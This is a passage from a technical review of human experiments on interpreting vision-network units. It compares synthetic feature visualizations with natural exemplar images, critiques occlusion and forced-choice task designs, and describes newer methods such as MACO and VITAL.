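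Borowski and colleagues did not try two changes to the design that would show how much of the exemplars' lead depends on the match between reference and query images. The first is to keep the ImageNet exemplars but take the query images from another collection, preferably one that breaks up the usual combinations of features. If the exemplars then lost much of their lead, it probably came from features that they and the original query images happened to share. The second is to use synthetic query images. If people simply match pictures by style, synthetic references should then do better than photographs.

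Even these changes would not show directly whether people know which part of an image matters. Zimmermann and colleagues asked participants to predict the effect of covering part of a photograph, an idea they credit to reviewers and audiences who commented on the earlier paper.

### Unequal activations and extreme photographs

The synthetic reference images nearly always activated the units about ten times as strongly as the reference photographs did. This could make them more helpful, since they show the pattern that most activates the unit in a more concentrated form, or less helpful, since none of the photographs a participant must judge activates the unit nearly as strongly.

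Borowski and colleagues tried to remove the difference in activation by stopping the optimization as soon as the activation matched that of the exemplars. The resulting images had little color contrast and hardly any recognizable features, and they looked no more like photographs than before. Using them would have put the optimized images at a disadvantage, so it was fairer to use the finished ones. However, this means the experiments cannot separate the effect of an image's style from the effect of its activation.

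All the query images came from the two ends of the ranking. For each unit in the main experiment, the query pool held 40 photographs, or 0.08% of the validation set. Participants never judged the rest, which includes nearly everything the network encounters in normal use. The researchers warn that synthetic images may help less when the activations are less extreme. The same may be true of exemplars, because a photograph with a middling activation may contain only a trace of the feature, and seeing nine clear examples may not prepare a viewer for that. These data don't show whether the gap between the two would grow or shrink.

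The experiments also tested only one visualization method, with the same parameters for all layers, on one network. The researchers note that tuning the parameters to each layer might improve the scores, and they leave open whether other visualization methods would do better. Later experiments have extended the task to nine models. In their conference talk, Borowski and colleagues nevertheless asked that "interpretability methods", and not only feature visualizations, improve on natural images. This is a reasonable challenge, but it is not yet evidence that other methods would do worse than natural images.

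## Testing whether people can predict the effect of hiding part of an image

Someone who thinks that a dog-eye detector responds to whole dog heads can usually still tell which of two ordinary photographs activates it more. The mistake should start to matter when part of the picture is hidden. If a patch covers the dog's ears and muzzle but leaves its eyes visible, this person will wrongly expect the activation to collapse.

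*Feature Visualization* and *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a later article in Distill, claim that synthetic images isolate what causes a unit to respond. If so, people who see these images should be able to predict what happens to the response when a cause is hidden. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether they can. Their project page names Chris Olah, the lead author of *Feature Visualization*, among the people whose comments prompted the study.

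### The occlusion task

The participant sees nine strongly activating reference images on the left. The right side shows a new photograph that also activates the unit very strongly and, below it, two copies of that photograph, each with a square patch covering a different part. The participant picks the copy that activates the unit more. This is a simplified form of counterfactual simulation, since people choose between two interventions instead of thinking of one themselves.

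The patch measures 90 by 90 pixels and has the average color of the pixels it covers. Its sides are 40% as long as the image's, so it hides 16% of the picture. Write $x_p$ for the photograph $x$ with the patch at position $p$. The researchers computed the unit's activation for every possible position and kept the two extremes:

$$p_{\text{low}} = \arg\min_p a(x_p), \qquad p_{\text{high}} = \arg\max_p a(x_p)$$

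The correct answer is the copy with the patch at $p_{\text{high}}$, where hiding part of the picture does the least damage to the activation.

The experiment used 18 of the randomly chosen InceptionV1 units from the earlier laboratory study, two from each of nine layers. In each layer, one unit came from the branch with 3×3 filters and the other from the pooling branch. Every participant answered one question about each unit. Each unit had ten photographs, which made 180 different questions, and every group answered the same ones.

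Each of five groups contained 50 crowdworkers who had passed the attention checks. The groups differed in their reference images:

- **Synthetic:** nine feature visualizations.
- **Natural:** nine natural exemplars.
- **Mixed:** five natural exemplars and four feature visualizations.
- **Blurred:** nine natural exemplars, blurred everywhere except in one square the size of the patch. The researchers placed this square where it kept the unit's activation highest, so it pointed to the part of the photograph that mattered most.
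- **None:** no reference images.

The two first authors also answered every question under all five conditions to estimate how well people could do if they were engaged and fully understood the task.

### A tie where synthetic images should have won

| Reference images | Crowdworkers | Two experts | Crowdworkers' time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% | 7.1 s |
| Natural | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% | 6.1 s |
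| Mixed | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% | 7.8 s |
| Blurred | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% | 9.0 s |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% | 3.9 s |

The margins are two standard errors. (The abstract lists 68% for synthetic images, but the body of the paper and the project page list 67%.) The only statistically significant differences were between the group without references and each of the other groups.

Crowdworkers therefore did equally well with synthetic and natural images, and experts did slightly better with natural ones. Combining the results for the two crowdsourced groups gives a difference of 0 ± 5 points. This rules out a large advantage for synthetic images on these units, but the two could still differ by more than 3 points. The margins of error also reflect only the differences between participants. With just 18 units tested, another sample of units might favor either kind of image by more than these margins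 allow.

Borowski and colleagues found a 10-point lead for natural exemplars on the earlier task with unaltered photographs. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated that task with 260 crowdworkers and nine units, the lead was larger, with 84 ± 3% for natural exemplars and 65 ± 3% for synthetic images. Comparing these figures with the occlusion results suggests that the gap closed because natural exemplars did worse, not because synthetic images did better. The comparison is rough, since the tasks differ in more than the patches, but it fits the suspicion that the earlier task made natural exemplars look more useful than they are. It gives no sign that synthetic images help more when the task tests causal understanding.

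### Combining the images, or pointing to the right place

Researchers often look at synthetic and natural images side by side, and the mixed group tested whether this helps. This group also saw nine images in total, so the comparison with exemplars alone was fair. Replacing four of the exemplars with synthetic images changed crowdworkers' accuracy by 0 ± 4 points. The experts' accuracy was 5 points lower with the mixture than with exemplars alone, but this is weak evidence of harm because there were only two experts, who had written the study and were seeing the same photographs for at least the third time.

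The result for the blurred exemplars is more puzzling, because people took longer and did no better. The researchers expected that blurring might improve performance. If the trouble with photographs is that viewers can't tell which part the unit responds to, blurring the other parts should solve much of it. Perhaps the blur removed context that people needed to recognize what they were looking at. People may also have understood the unit better, but the task didn't measure the improvement. No group did markedly better than the rest, so the experiment doesn't prove that the task can detect a good explanation when people have one.

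### What people can guess without knowing the unit

The 60% scored by people without references shows that the query images themselves give away part of the answer. Zimmermann and colleagues checked how far some simple rules would get, none of which uses any information about the unit:

| Rule for choosing a copy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Keep the center of the photograph visible | 49% |
| Keep the main object visible | 63% |
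| Cover the region with less variation in its pixels, such as blue sky | 63% |
| Keep visible the region that people are more likely to look at | Below 63% |

Three of the researchers judged which object was the main one, and a model of human eye movements called DeepGaze IIE made the predictions for the last rule. In 58 of the 180 questions, the three couldn't settle on a main object, so the researchers counted their answers as coin flips. The 63% is the average of their individual scores. Using the majority vote of the three instead raised the rule's score to 70 ± 2%, higher than any group of crowdworkers scored. A vote of three has an advantage over one person answering alone, but the score is still striking because the three ignored the unit.

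These rules probably work because the network learned to recognize objects, so many of its units respond to something on the object and few depend on a patch of sky. An accuracy of 67% is therefore weak evidence that people understood a unit. Only the 7-point gain over the group without references could come from the explanation, and since the margin of error is about 5 points, the true gain may be as small as 2 points.

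The reference images may not account for all of the gain. Crowdworkers with reference images had to answer all four questions in a practice block correctly, within five attempts, before their data counted. The group without references did not have to, because their practice questions had no obvious answer. The rule may therefore have removed some weaker participants, but only from the four groups with references. The two experts, who each did both conditions, also gained 7 points from synthetic images, but they always did the condition without references first, so practice could have helped them later.

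### Is a square patch too blunt?

Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a patch of fixed size and shape can't precisely cover the part of an image that drives a unit. This imprecision could hide an advantage of synthetic images in two ways.

The patch may be too large to distinguish between similar explanations of a unit, but that can't explain why people with synthetic images were wrong a third of the time. In a close-up of a dog, a square that hides the eyes also hides much of the head, while the other square may land on the grass. People who think the unit detects eyes and people who think it detects heads will then choose the same copy, and both will be right. This would produce a tie at a high score, since anyone who had recognized the cause should have found such questions easy.

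The patch can also be too small. If a unit responds to fur and fur fills most of a photograph, a square hides roughly the same amount of fur wherever it goes, so the two copies activate the unit almost equally. Even a viewer who knows what the unit responds to has to guess. Such questions pull every group toward the same low score, and the experiment evidently contained some. The difference in activation between the two copies varied widely, and people tended to be right more often when it was larger. The rank correlation between this difference and accuracy was about 0.49 for units from the pooling branch, but much weaker for units from the 3×3 branch. Accuracy on most units was close to chance or a little above it. One unit in mixed5a, which seems to respond to yellow and black, was easy with any kind of reference image, while people did clearly worse than chance on one in mixed3b.

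The consistency of people's choices helps to judge how much the patches could be hiding. Zimmermann and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two people agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, so $\kappa$ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Pairs of people compared | $\kappa$ |
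|---|---|
| Both saw natural exemplars | 0.33 ± 0.05 |
| Both saw no references | 0.28 ± 0.06 |
| One saw natural exemplars, the other synthetic images | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| Both saw synthetic images | 0.14 ± 0.04 |

Agreement was fairly low in every group, which suggests that the patches weren't so large that different beliefs about a unit led to the same answer. People with synthetic images agreed least, even less than people who had no references. Ambiguous questions would lower agreement, but they don't explain this difference because all groups answered the same questions. Most likely, the synthetic images led people away from the obvious guesses and toward different ones. If the images had made the cause clear, people should have agreed on it.

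High agreement also doesn't prove understanding. People who saw natural exemplars agreed more with the eye-movement rule ($\kappa$ = 0.40 ± 0.07) than with one another, so some of their consistency may come from keeping the most eye-catching part of the picture visible. The researchers suggest that people take more consistent information from natural images because those images are more familiar.

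The evidence suggests that the task is too insensitive to rule out a modest difference between the two kinds of image. It is less likely to have missed a large advantage for synthetic images, since people who saw them were often wrong and agreed little with each other.

### A sharper test

A better test of the original claim would place both patches on parts of the image that a viewer could plausibly take for the cause. One copy could hide a dog's eyes and the other an equal area of its muzzle, with patches that follow the outlines of these parts. The position of the second patch can strongly affect scores. When *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) reused the task for newer synthetic images, people without references scored 83% in a pilot because that patch often fell on the background, so the researchers moved it.

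*What is Missing?* (2026) studies units that respond to the absence of something. If a photograph contains something that suppresses such a unit, the patch that covers it may leave the activation highest. Nine reference images that maximally activate a unit don't show people what suppresses it, so a test that includes these units should also show the images that activate them least.

Editing the image would allow changes that a patch cannot make. An experimenter could remove the tennis ball from one copy of a photograph of a dog with a ball, remove the dog from another, and ask participants which copy still activates the unit. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to describe units, similarly checks its descriptions by having a generative model remove the described object from a photograph while keeping the rest of the scene, then measuring how far the activation drops. The editing sometimes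 fails to remove the object or leaves artifacts, so it can be hard to tell whether an unexpected result comes from a wrong description or a bad edit. In a human study, experimenters would need to inspect the edited images and include edits to irrelevant parts of the scene, which should barely change the activation.

Patches can introduce artifacts too. Zimmermann and colleagues compared the network's five most likely labels before and after covering part of each image, and found that they agreed for 97.8% of the images. This suggests that the patches had little effect on the network's overall response, but it is a weak check on a single unit, whose activation could change a lot without affecting those labels.

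The experimenter should also require a minimum difference in activation between the two copies, relative to the original photograph:

$$d = \frac{a(x_{p_{\text{high}}}) - a(x_{p_{\text{low}}})}{a(x)}$$

Suppose the original image gives an activation of 8. If the two copies give 7 and 3, then $d = 0.5$, and a person who understands the unit has a real difference to predict. If they give 7 and 6.5, then $d$ is only about 0.06, and the question mostly adds noise. Researchers should set the threshold for $d$ when they plan the study, before anyone has seen the answers.

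A large difference is not enough, because people in the pooling branch who saw no reference images also did better when the difference was larger (a correlation of about 0.43). Presumably the more damaging patch then tended to cover something conspicuous. The experimenter should therefore select questions on which the simple rules are wrong as often as they are right. The rule of keeping the main object visible would then do no better than chance, and people would have to learn something about the unit from the reference images to do well.

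## Setting the difficulty and measuring the real chance level

The significance of an 80% accuracy depends on how hard the questions were and how well people would have done without understanding the unit. Borowski and colleagues made their questions as easy as they could and planned to try harder ones later. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested harder questions as part of a much larger experiment, and accuracy dropped steeply. Colin and colleagues then found that people can beat 50% in this task even when the images meant to show what activates the unit carry almost no information about it.

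### From one network to nine

Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether vision networks have become easier to understand as they have grown. They ran the same forced-choice task, with nine minimal and nine maximal reference images, on nine networks ranging in size from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). Two of the nine were vision transformers (ViTs), a newer design that cuts an image into patches and combines information across them. Some networks were trained only on ImageNet, while others were first trained on 400 million captioned images.

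For the main comparison, the researchers drew 84 units at random from each network and had 30 crowdworkers judge each unit. The whole experiment covered 767 units and produced 133,310 responses, of which the researchers kept 76,000. Workers failed the quality checks if they needed more than three attempts at the practice trials, read the instructions for less than 15 seconds, missed more than one of five catch trials, finished unusually fast or slowly, or chose the same position on the screen in over 90% of trials. Another 10,570 responses were excluded only because the worker had taken part before. About 35% of all responses therefore failed on quality, even though the study admitted only workers with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99%. The researchers paid for these responses too, so a similar study would need to budget for them.

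With natural exemplars, people were right about 80% of the time on every network. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the ViTs did somewhat worse. The researchers planned the study to detect differences of about 10 points between networks, so it could have missed smaller ones.

Exemplars helped people more than synthetic images did on all seven networks for which people saw both. The researchers made no synthetic images for the ViTs, because the method available for them relied on adding large-scale noise, which amounts to a random search. One of the seven networks was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. This training should make its synthetic images cleaner, because optimization runs into fewer adversarial patterns. Those images did help people significantly more than the ones for the ordinary ResNet-50, and more than those for any other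 network except GoogLeNet, but exemplars were still far more helpful.

One objection to the first experiments was that they used the same optimization settings for every layer. Zimmermann and colleagues partly answered it by tuning the settings for each unit separately. They looked for the strongest diversity term at which the synthetic images still activated the unit at least as much as every photograph in the dataset, and ran each optimization for at least 2,500 steps. Because they tuned for activation and variety rather than for how well people understood the images, other settings might still do better. They estimated that generating synthetic images for 100 units in each of seven networks used 600 kilowatt-hours of electricity, while finding exemplars in all nine networks used about 9 kilowatt-hours.

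People also judged their own answers better when the reference images were photographs. Their confident answers were then right more often than their unconfident ones on almost all networks. With synthetic images, this held for at most two networks, so someone who misreads a synthetic image may not realize it.

The researchers released their data as ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI). IMI contains every answer with its confidence rating and reaction time, along with the query and reference images, so a researcher can test a new explanation on the same units and questions. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) later used IMI to calibrate and check an automated score.

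However, a study that tests a new method on the units where exemplars scored worst also needs to retest the exemplars with a new group. With 30 answers per unit, a unit whose true accuracy is 80% can easily score anywhere from 65% to 95%. Some units therefore scored low by chance and would score higher in a second test with the same exemplars.

### Moving the query images toward the middle

The main comparison used only easy questions. For each unit, the researchers used the 180 photographs with the highest activations as candidates for reference images and the next 20 as query images. They then repeated the experiment on two networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captioned images (CLIP ResNet-50), using less extreme query images but still taking the reference images from the extremes.

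ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million photographs, which gives the following approximate ranks:

| Difficulty | Strongly activating query image | Approximate rank |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Just below the reference images | 181 to 200 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 12,800 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 64,000 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 192,000 |

Harder questions also used weakly activating query images from closer to the middle of the activation range. Borowski and colleagues' questions fall between easy and medium on this scale, since their strongly activating query images came from about the top 0.2%.

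Accuracy with exemplars fell sharply at medium difficulty and kept falling as the questions got harder. With synthetic images, which the researchers tested only on ResNet-50 and only up to medium difficulty, it fell close to 50%. (The paper charts these results without exact values. The chart labels the harder synthetic condition "hard", but the text and caption place it at the 99th percentile, which is medium difficulty.) A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do. People who have seen eighteen of a unit's most extreme images have evidently learned rather little about how it responds to the rest.

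Scores fell for almost every unit on the harder task, and the size of the drop had little to do with the unit's score on the easy task. A high score on the easy task is therefore a poor guide to whether people could predict the unit's response to more ordinary images.

Because of an oversight, only 63 of the 80 units in this part of the study were used at every difficulty. Accuracy fell in the same way on those 63.

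A new method could still beat exemplars on harder questions. The easy task only requires people to recognize the kind of picture that activates a unit most. A method that also taught them how the unit responds to weaker cases, such as a partly hidden dog or fur of a slightly different texture, would score no higher for it. Harder questions would test this knowledge, and people shown exemplars make many more errors on them, so there is more room for improvement.

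### How hard is too hard?

Questions can also be so hard that nobody's explanation makes much difference. A simple model shows the effect. Suppose that the probability of a correct answer is

$$A = \Phi(k \cdot g)$$

where $g$ measures how clearly the two query images differ, $k$ measures how well the explanation lets a person see that difference, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% at zero and approaches 100% for large values. Let $k$ be 1 for exemplars and 1.5 for a new method. The last column applies the earlier sample-size formula, before any allowance for repeated trials by the same person.

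| $g$ | Exemplars | New method | Difference | Trials per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 99.9% | 2 points | 400 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 93.3% | 9 points | 180 |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 77.3% | 8 points | 450 |
| 0.2 | 57.9% | 61.8% | 4 points | 2,500 |

The new method is better by the same factor in every row, but this would be easiest to detect if exemplars scored between 80% and 90%. Lapses of attention, which the model does not include, would lower the ideal exemplar score.

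By this reckoning, the easy task was hard enough for crowdworkers, who scored about 80%. Its weakness is what it tests. It would be sensible to use two levels, the easy one and the hardest one at which a pilot shows that exemplars still clearly help, and to report them separately. A method might tie with exemplars on the easy level and beat them on the hard one, and an average over both could hide that useful result.

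On the harder level, a new method also has a stronger baseline to beat. Zimmermann and colleagues moved the query images away from the extremes but left the reference images there. Nine photographs spread between the 85th percentile and the top might teach people much more about moderate activations, without requiring any more images. If a new method beats the nine top-ranked photographs but not a spread like this, the spread is the improvement to adopt.

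The harder questions could be unfair if a unit responds very strongly to one kind of thing and moderately to another, because the reference images would then show the first kind while the query images might show the second. The researchers looked for signs of this in 15 randomly chosen GoogLeNet units. Each unit's activation distribution had a single peak and a smooth tail, with no separate bump for the strongest images, so they expected the query images to show much the same behavior as the reference images.

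This check is weaker than it looks, because the 15 units came from neither of the two networks in the harder test and because a smooth tail can still contain a mixture. A polysemantic unit that responds most to cat faces and slightly less to fronts of cars may not have a separate bump for either. A good explanation should still show that the unit responds to both, so such cases are better seen as failures of the reference images than as flaws in the test.

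### The floor under the forced choice

Some participants in the laboratory experiments chose answers by elimination. Colin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a unit whose minimal images make it obvious that it doesn't detect corn. If one of the query images shows corn, the other must be correct, so a participant can choose it without knowing what the unit detects.

To measure how well people can do by such elimination, Colin and colleagues reran the task on two of the nine networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They kept the minimal images but replaced the maximal ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, around place 25,000 out of 50,000. If people could succeed only by understanding what activates the unit, they should have scored 50%.

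| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 46 |
| Trials | 2,480 | 1,840 |
| Accuracy with mid-ranked images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95% interval | 58.1% to 62.0% | 51.3% to 55.9% |
| Accuracy with real exemplars (2023) | 83% | 80% |
| Difference between the two accuracies | 23 points | 26 points |

The intervals treat every trial as independent, which makes them too narrow. With 40 trials per person and the correlation of 0.05 assumed earlier for illustration, they would be about 1.7 times as wide. The interval for ResNet-50 would still be clearly above 50%, but the interval for ViT-B/32 would just reach 50%.

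People had higher raw accuracy on ResNet-50 than on ViT-B/32, but they did better on ViT-B/32 once each network's measured chance level was subtracted. Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores from this task are not comparable across networks. (They report the difference for ViT-B/32 as 27 points, while the rounded accuracies give 26.4.)

The reversal itself depends on how one makes the correction. Instead of subtracting, one can ask how many of the errors people made with the mid-ranked images the real exemplars removed. With $A$ for accuracy and $c$ for the measured chance level, this share is

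$$\frac{A-c}{1-c}$$

It comes to 23/40, or 57.5%, for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4, or 56.9%, for ViT-B/32, which are nearly equal. Under either correction, ResNet-50's 3-point lead is not evidence that its units are easier to understand, but this doesn't mean that ViT-B/32's units are easier.

Whether 60% is the right chance level depends on the claim. The control with mid-ranked images is the right comparison for a claim about what maximal images convey. But the minimal images are also part of the explanation, since someone who knows what a unit ignores or what suppresses it knows something about the unit. A claim about the whole set of eighteen images should therefore be compared with a group that saw no reference images, which scored close to 50% in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues on GoogLeNet.

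Harder questions should also lower the real chance level. Colin and colleagues measured it only in the original, easy version of the task, where the weakly activating query image ranks right next to the minimal reference images and is likely to resemble them. As the query images move toward the middle of the ranking, this resemblance should fade, making it harder to answer by elimination. Part of the drop in accuracy on harder questions may therefore come from losing this shortcut rather than from a lack of understanding that the easy questions had concealed. Researchers who vary the difficulty need to measure the chance level again each time they change it.

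### Does elimination explain why exemplars won?

A high floor distorts a comparison between two explanations mainly if elimination helps one group more than the other.

It may well do so here. The weakly activating query image is a photograph, and a photograph of corn is presumably easier to match to nine other photographs of corn than to nine synthetic patterns. Three participants in the laboratory experiments stressed that the minimal images were important to their decisions. Adding reference images, including minimal ones, also raised accuracy more in those experiments when the images were photographs. Some of the exemplars' lead could therefore come from helping participants rule out the weakly activating image.

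But exemplars also did better when Borowski and colleagues showed only maximal images, so participants had no minimal images to help them rule out answers. Elimination therefore probably enlarged the exemplars' lead rather than creating it, though this is an inference from experiments designed for other purposes. Colin and colleagues ran their control only with photographs, so we don't know how large the shortcut is with synthetic images.

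A direct test would run the control for both kinds of reference image. One group would see natural minimal images and uninformative photographs, as before. The other would see synthetic minimal images and synthetic images made for other, randomly chosen units, which carry no information about the unit being tested. If the first group scored 60% and the second 52%, then up to 8 points of the exemplars' lead on those units could come from elimination. An easier remedy is to leave out the minimal images for everyone, though this would lower accuracy in both groups.

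### Pointing and describing instead of choosing

Colin and colleagues went further and dropped the forced choice. Their two new tasks include no minimal images and no second query image to rule out. The team tested six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on ImageNet's labels. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models, trained on broad data to serve many purposes.

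People had to understand features, which were directions that sparse autoencoders had found in each network's final representation, rather than single units. The researchers took one photograph from each of 559 broad classes and picked the three features that mattered most to the network's classification of it. This gave 1,677 trials and between 545 and 1,305 different features per network.

In the *localizability* task, participants study the explanation of a feature and then click on the part of a new photograph where they expect the feature to be active. The researchers compare the click with a heatmap made by RISE, a method that repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. Let $p$ be the share of the photograph's pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than at the clicked spot, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The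 score is

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] \dfrac12 + \dfrac{p-p_\mu}{2(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on the hottest spot scores 1, and a click on a spot with the average value scores 0.5. If a feature is active only in a small part of the photograph, so that 80% of the pixels are below average, a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.75. If the activity is spread out and half the pixels are below average, the same click scores 0.9. The adjustment is meant to make scores comparable between concentrated and diffuse features.

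Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance, but random clicking would not generally earn 0.5. A random click is equally likely to land at any percentile. It averages 0.25 if it falls below the mean value and 0.75 if it falls above, so its expected score is

$$\frac{p_\mu}{4} + \frac{3(1-p_\mu)}{4} = \frac34 - \frac{p_\mu}{2}$$

This is 0.5 for the diffuse feature in the example but only 0.35 for the concentrated one.

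People don't click at random either. Many would presumably click on the main object if they had no better idea, and this may work well, because the researchers chose features that mattered for classifying particular photographs. Keeping the main object visible was a surprisingly successful rule in the occlusion task. The localizability task removes one shortcut, but every participant saw an explanation, so the study didn't measure the real chance level, which is what people would score without one.

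In the *semanticity* task, participants write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers score the descriptions in two ways:

- **Plausibility** is how well the description matches the nine exemplars, cropped around the spot where the feature is most active. CLIP measures the match. Text and images taken from different features average 0.19.
- **Agreement** is how similar the descriptions by different people are, as measured by a language model.

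The median scores were:

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability | 0.803 | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.714 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |

ViT-B scored higher on all three measures than the four foundation models, which are about the same size. Performance on tasks such as classifying images did not predict how well people understood a network's features. Networks whose features were active in small, confined regions scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for localizability, though this correlation is based on only six networks.

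The pattern depends partly on the method used to make the heatmaps. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method (HSIC), ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP.

If the semanticity task is used to compare explanations instead of networks, its plausibility scoring should change. Participants write their descriptions after seeing nine exemplars, and the score measures how well those descriptions fit crops of the same nine exemplars. This would favor exemplars over any other kind of explanation. It would also reward people for naming something that just happens to appear next to the feature in those photographs. Scoring the descriptions against photographs that no participant has seen would remove the first problem. It would also partly fix the second if the new photographs showed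 the feature without the things that usually appear next to it.

### Finding out which panel helps

Every participant in both tasks saw all three panels of the explanation together: the synthetic image, the exemplars and their heatmaps. Taking away one panel at a time would show which of them people need. The heatmaps mean little without the photographs they belong to, so they have to go when the exemplars go:

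| What the group sees | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| All three panels | The reference point for the next three groups |
| No synthetic image, but a tenth exemplar with its heatmap | What the synthetic image adds |
| No heatmaps | What the heatmaps add |
| Synthetic image only | What the exemplars and heatmaps add together |
| Exemplars only | The bar that any new method has to clear |
| No explanation | The measured chance level |

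The exemplars-only group is necessary because different panels can give people the same information. If the synthetic image and the heatmaps both direct people to the dog's eyes, removing just one may not reduce performance, so each would seem useless even though people need one of them.

Such a study is feasible, because six groups each answering the 1,677 localizability questions for ViT-B would give 10,062 responses, fewer than the roughly 13,400 that Colin and colleagues analyzed. The researchers should score the clicks against heatmaps from a second method as well as RISE, because people who have just studied nine RISE heatmaps may have learned where RISE tends to put its hot spots as well as where the feature is active.

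## Newer synthetic images and the limits of optimization

The synthetic images that did worse than natural exemplars, or at best equally well, were made with the 2017 method from *Feature Visualization* or a tuned version of it. Newer methods make far more recognizable images, and people do better with them than with the older ones. But none of the four human studies described below compared the newer images with natural exemplars, so the studies show only an improvement over earlier synthetic images.

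### MACO: borrowing the spectrum of a photograph

The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. People recognize objects mainly by phase. Low-frequency waves carry the coarse shapes, and high-frequency waves carry the fine detail.

The 2017 recipe adjusts both magnitude and phase, and it fails on newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* traces the failure to the magnitudes. The researchers used the recipe to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer, and on average these images had much more high-frequency energy than photographs. Older networks such as VGG did not have this problem.

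Their method, MACO, leaves the optimizer only the phases:

1. Take the Fourier transforms of many photographs and average their magnitudes. The result, $r$, serves for every unit.
2. Combine $r$ with a set of phases $\varphi$ and transform back to get an image.
3. Cut out a random crop, on average a quarter of the image, resize it and add a little noise.
4. Run the crop through the network and compute how the unit's activation would change with each phase.
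5. Adjust the phases and go back to step 2, for 256 rounds in all.

In symbols, with $\tau$ for the random crop and noise and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ for the transform back to an image,

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Bigl[a\bigl(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Without a penalty term, there is no balance to tune between activation and naturalness. The constraint limits how much fine detail an image contains but places almost no limit on its content, since random phases combined with natural magnitudes also satisfy it. It does exclude some images that might strongly activate a unit. For example, a picture filled with evenly spaced stripes concentrates its energy in a few waves, which the averaged magnitudes don't allow.

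MACO can also add a transparency mask. It averages the pixel gradients over the whole optimization and fades out the areas where the average is small.

The researchers tested MACO with a version of the occlusion task. They recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174. Each person saw images from the 2017 recipe, MACO images with the mask, MACO images without it, or no images at all. The questions covered 19 output units, each standing for a class such as hot dog, llama or obelisk, in each of three networks (VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer). Each person therefore answered 57 questions, and those shown images saw four synthetic images per question as the explanation.

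Both kinds of MACO image helped people significantly more than the 2017 images, which were not significantly better than nothing. The mask made no significant difference. The statistical model gives the effects in log-odds, which are easier to judge as accuracies. Suppose that a typical person without any images scores 60%, a figure chosen only for illustration:

| Images shown | Advantage over no images (log-odds) | Accuracy if no images gives 60% |
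|---|---|---|
| 2017 recipe | 0.26 | 66% |
| MACO with mask | 0.69 | 75% |
| MACO without mask | 0.92 | 79% |

This is a substantial improvement over the 2017 method. The exclusion rule probably doesn't explain the gain, because removing very low scorers should help the weaker groups most. A more serious weakness is that the statistical model allows some classes to be harder than others but assumes MACO's advantage is the same for all of them. With only 19 classes, the result is less certain to hold for other classes than the small p-values suggest.

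No group saw natural exemplars. Because the units tested were output units, it is also hard to guess how well exemplars would have explained the units that matter here, channels in the middle of a network. An explanation of an output unit for hot dogs succeeds if people can recognize a hot dog in it, and a photograph of one would presumably make that very easy. Channels in the middle of a network have no such obvious subject.

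### VITAL: matching the network's response to real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces activation maximization with a search for an image that the network's earlier layers respond to much as they do to a set of real images.

For an output unit, VITAL uses 50 random photographs of the class as its real images. For a hidden unit, it cuts the training photographs into patches and keeps the 50 that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph. These patches are natural exemplars, so VITAL starts from the same images that its synthetic ones would have to beat.

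It then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the real images through the network and record each channel's activation map in a few chosen layers.
2. Sort the values in each map from lowest to highest, and average the sorted lists over the real images.
3. Sort the values for the new image in the same way. Its lowest value gets the lowest average as its target, its second lowest gets the second lowest average, and so on.
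4. Change the pixels to reduce the squared differences between the values and their targets, and repeat.

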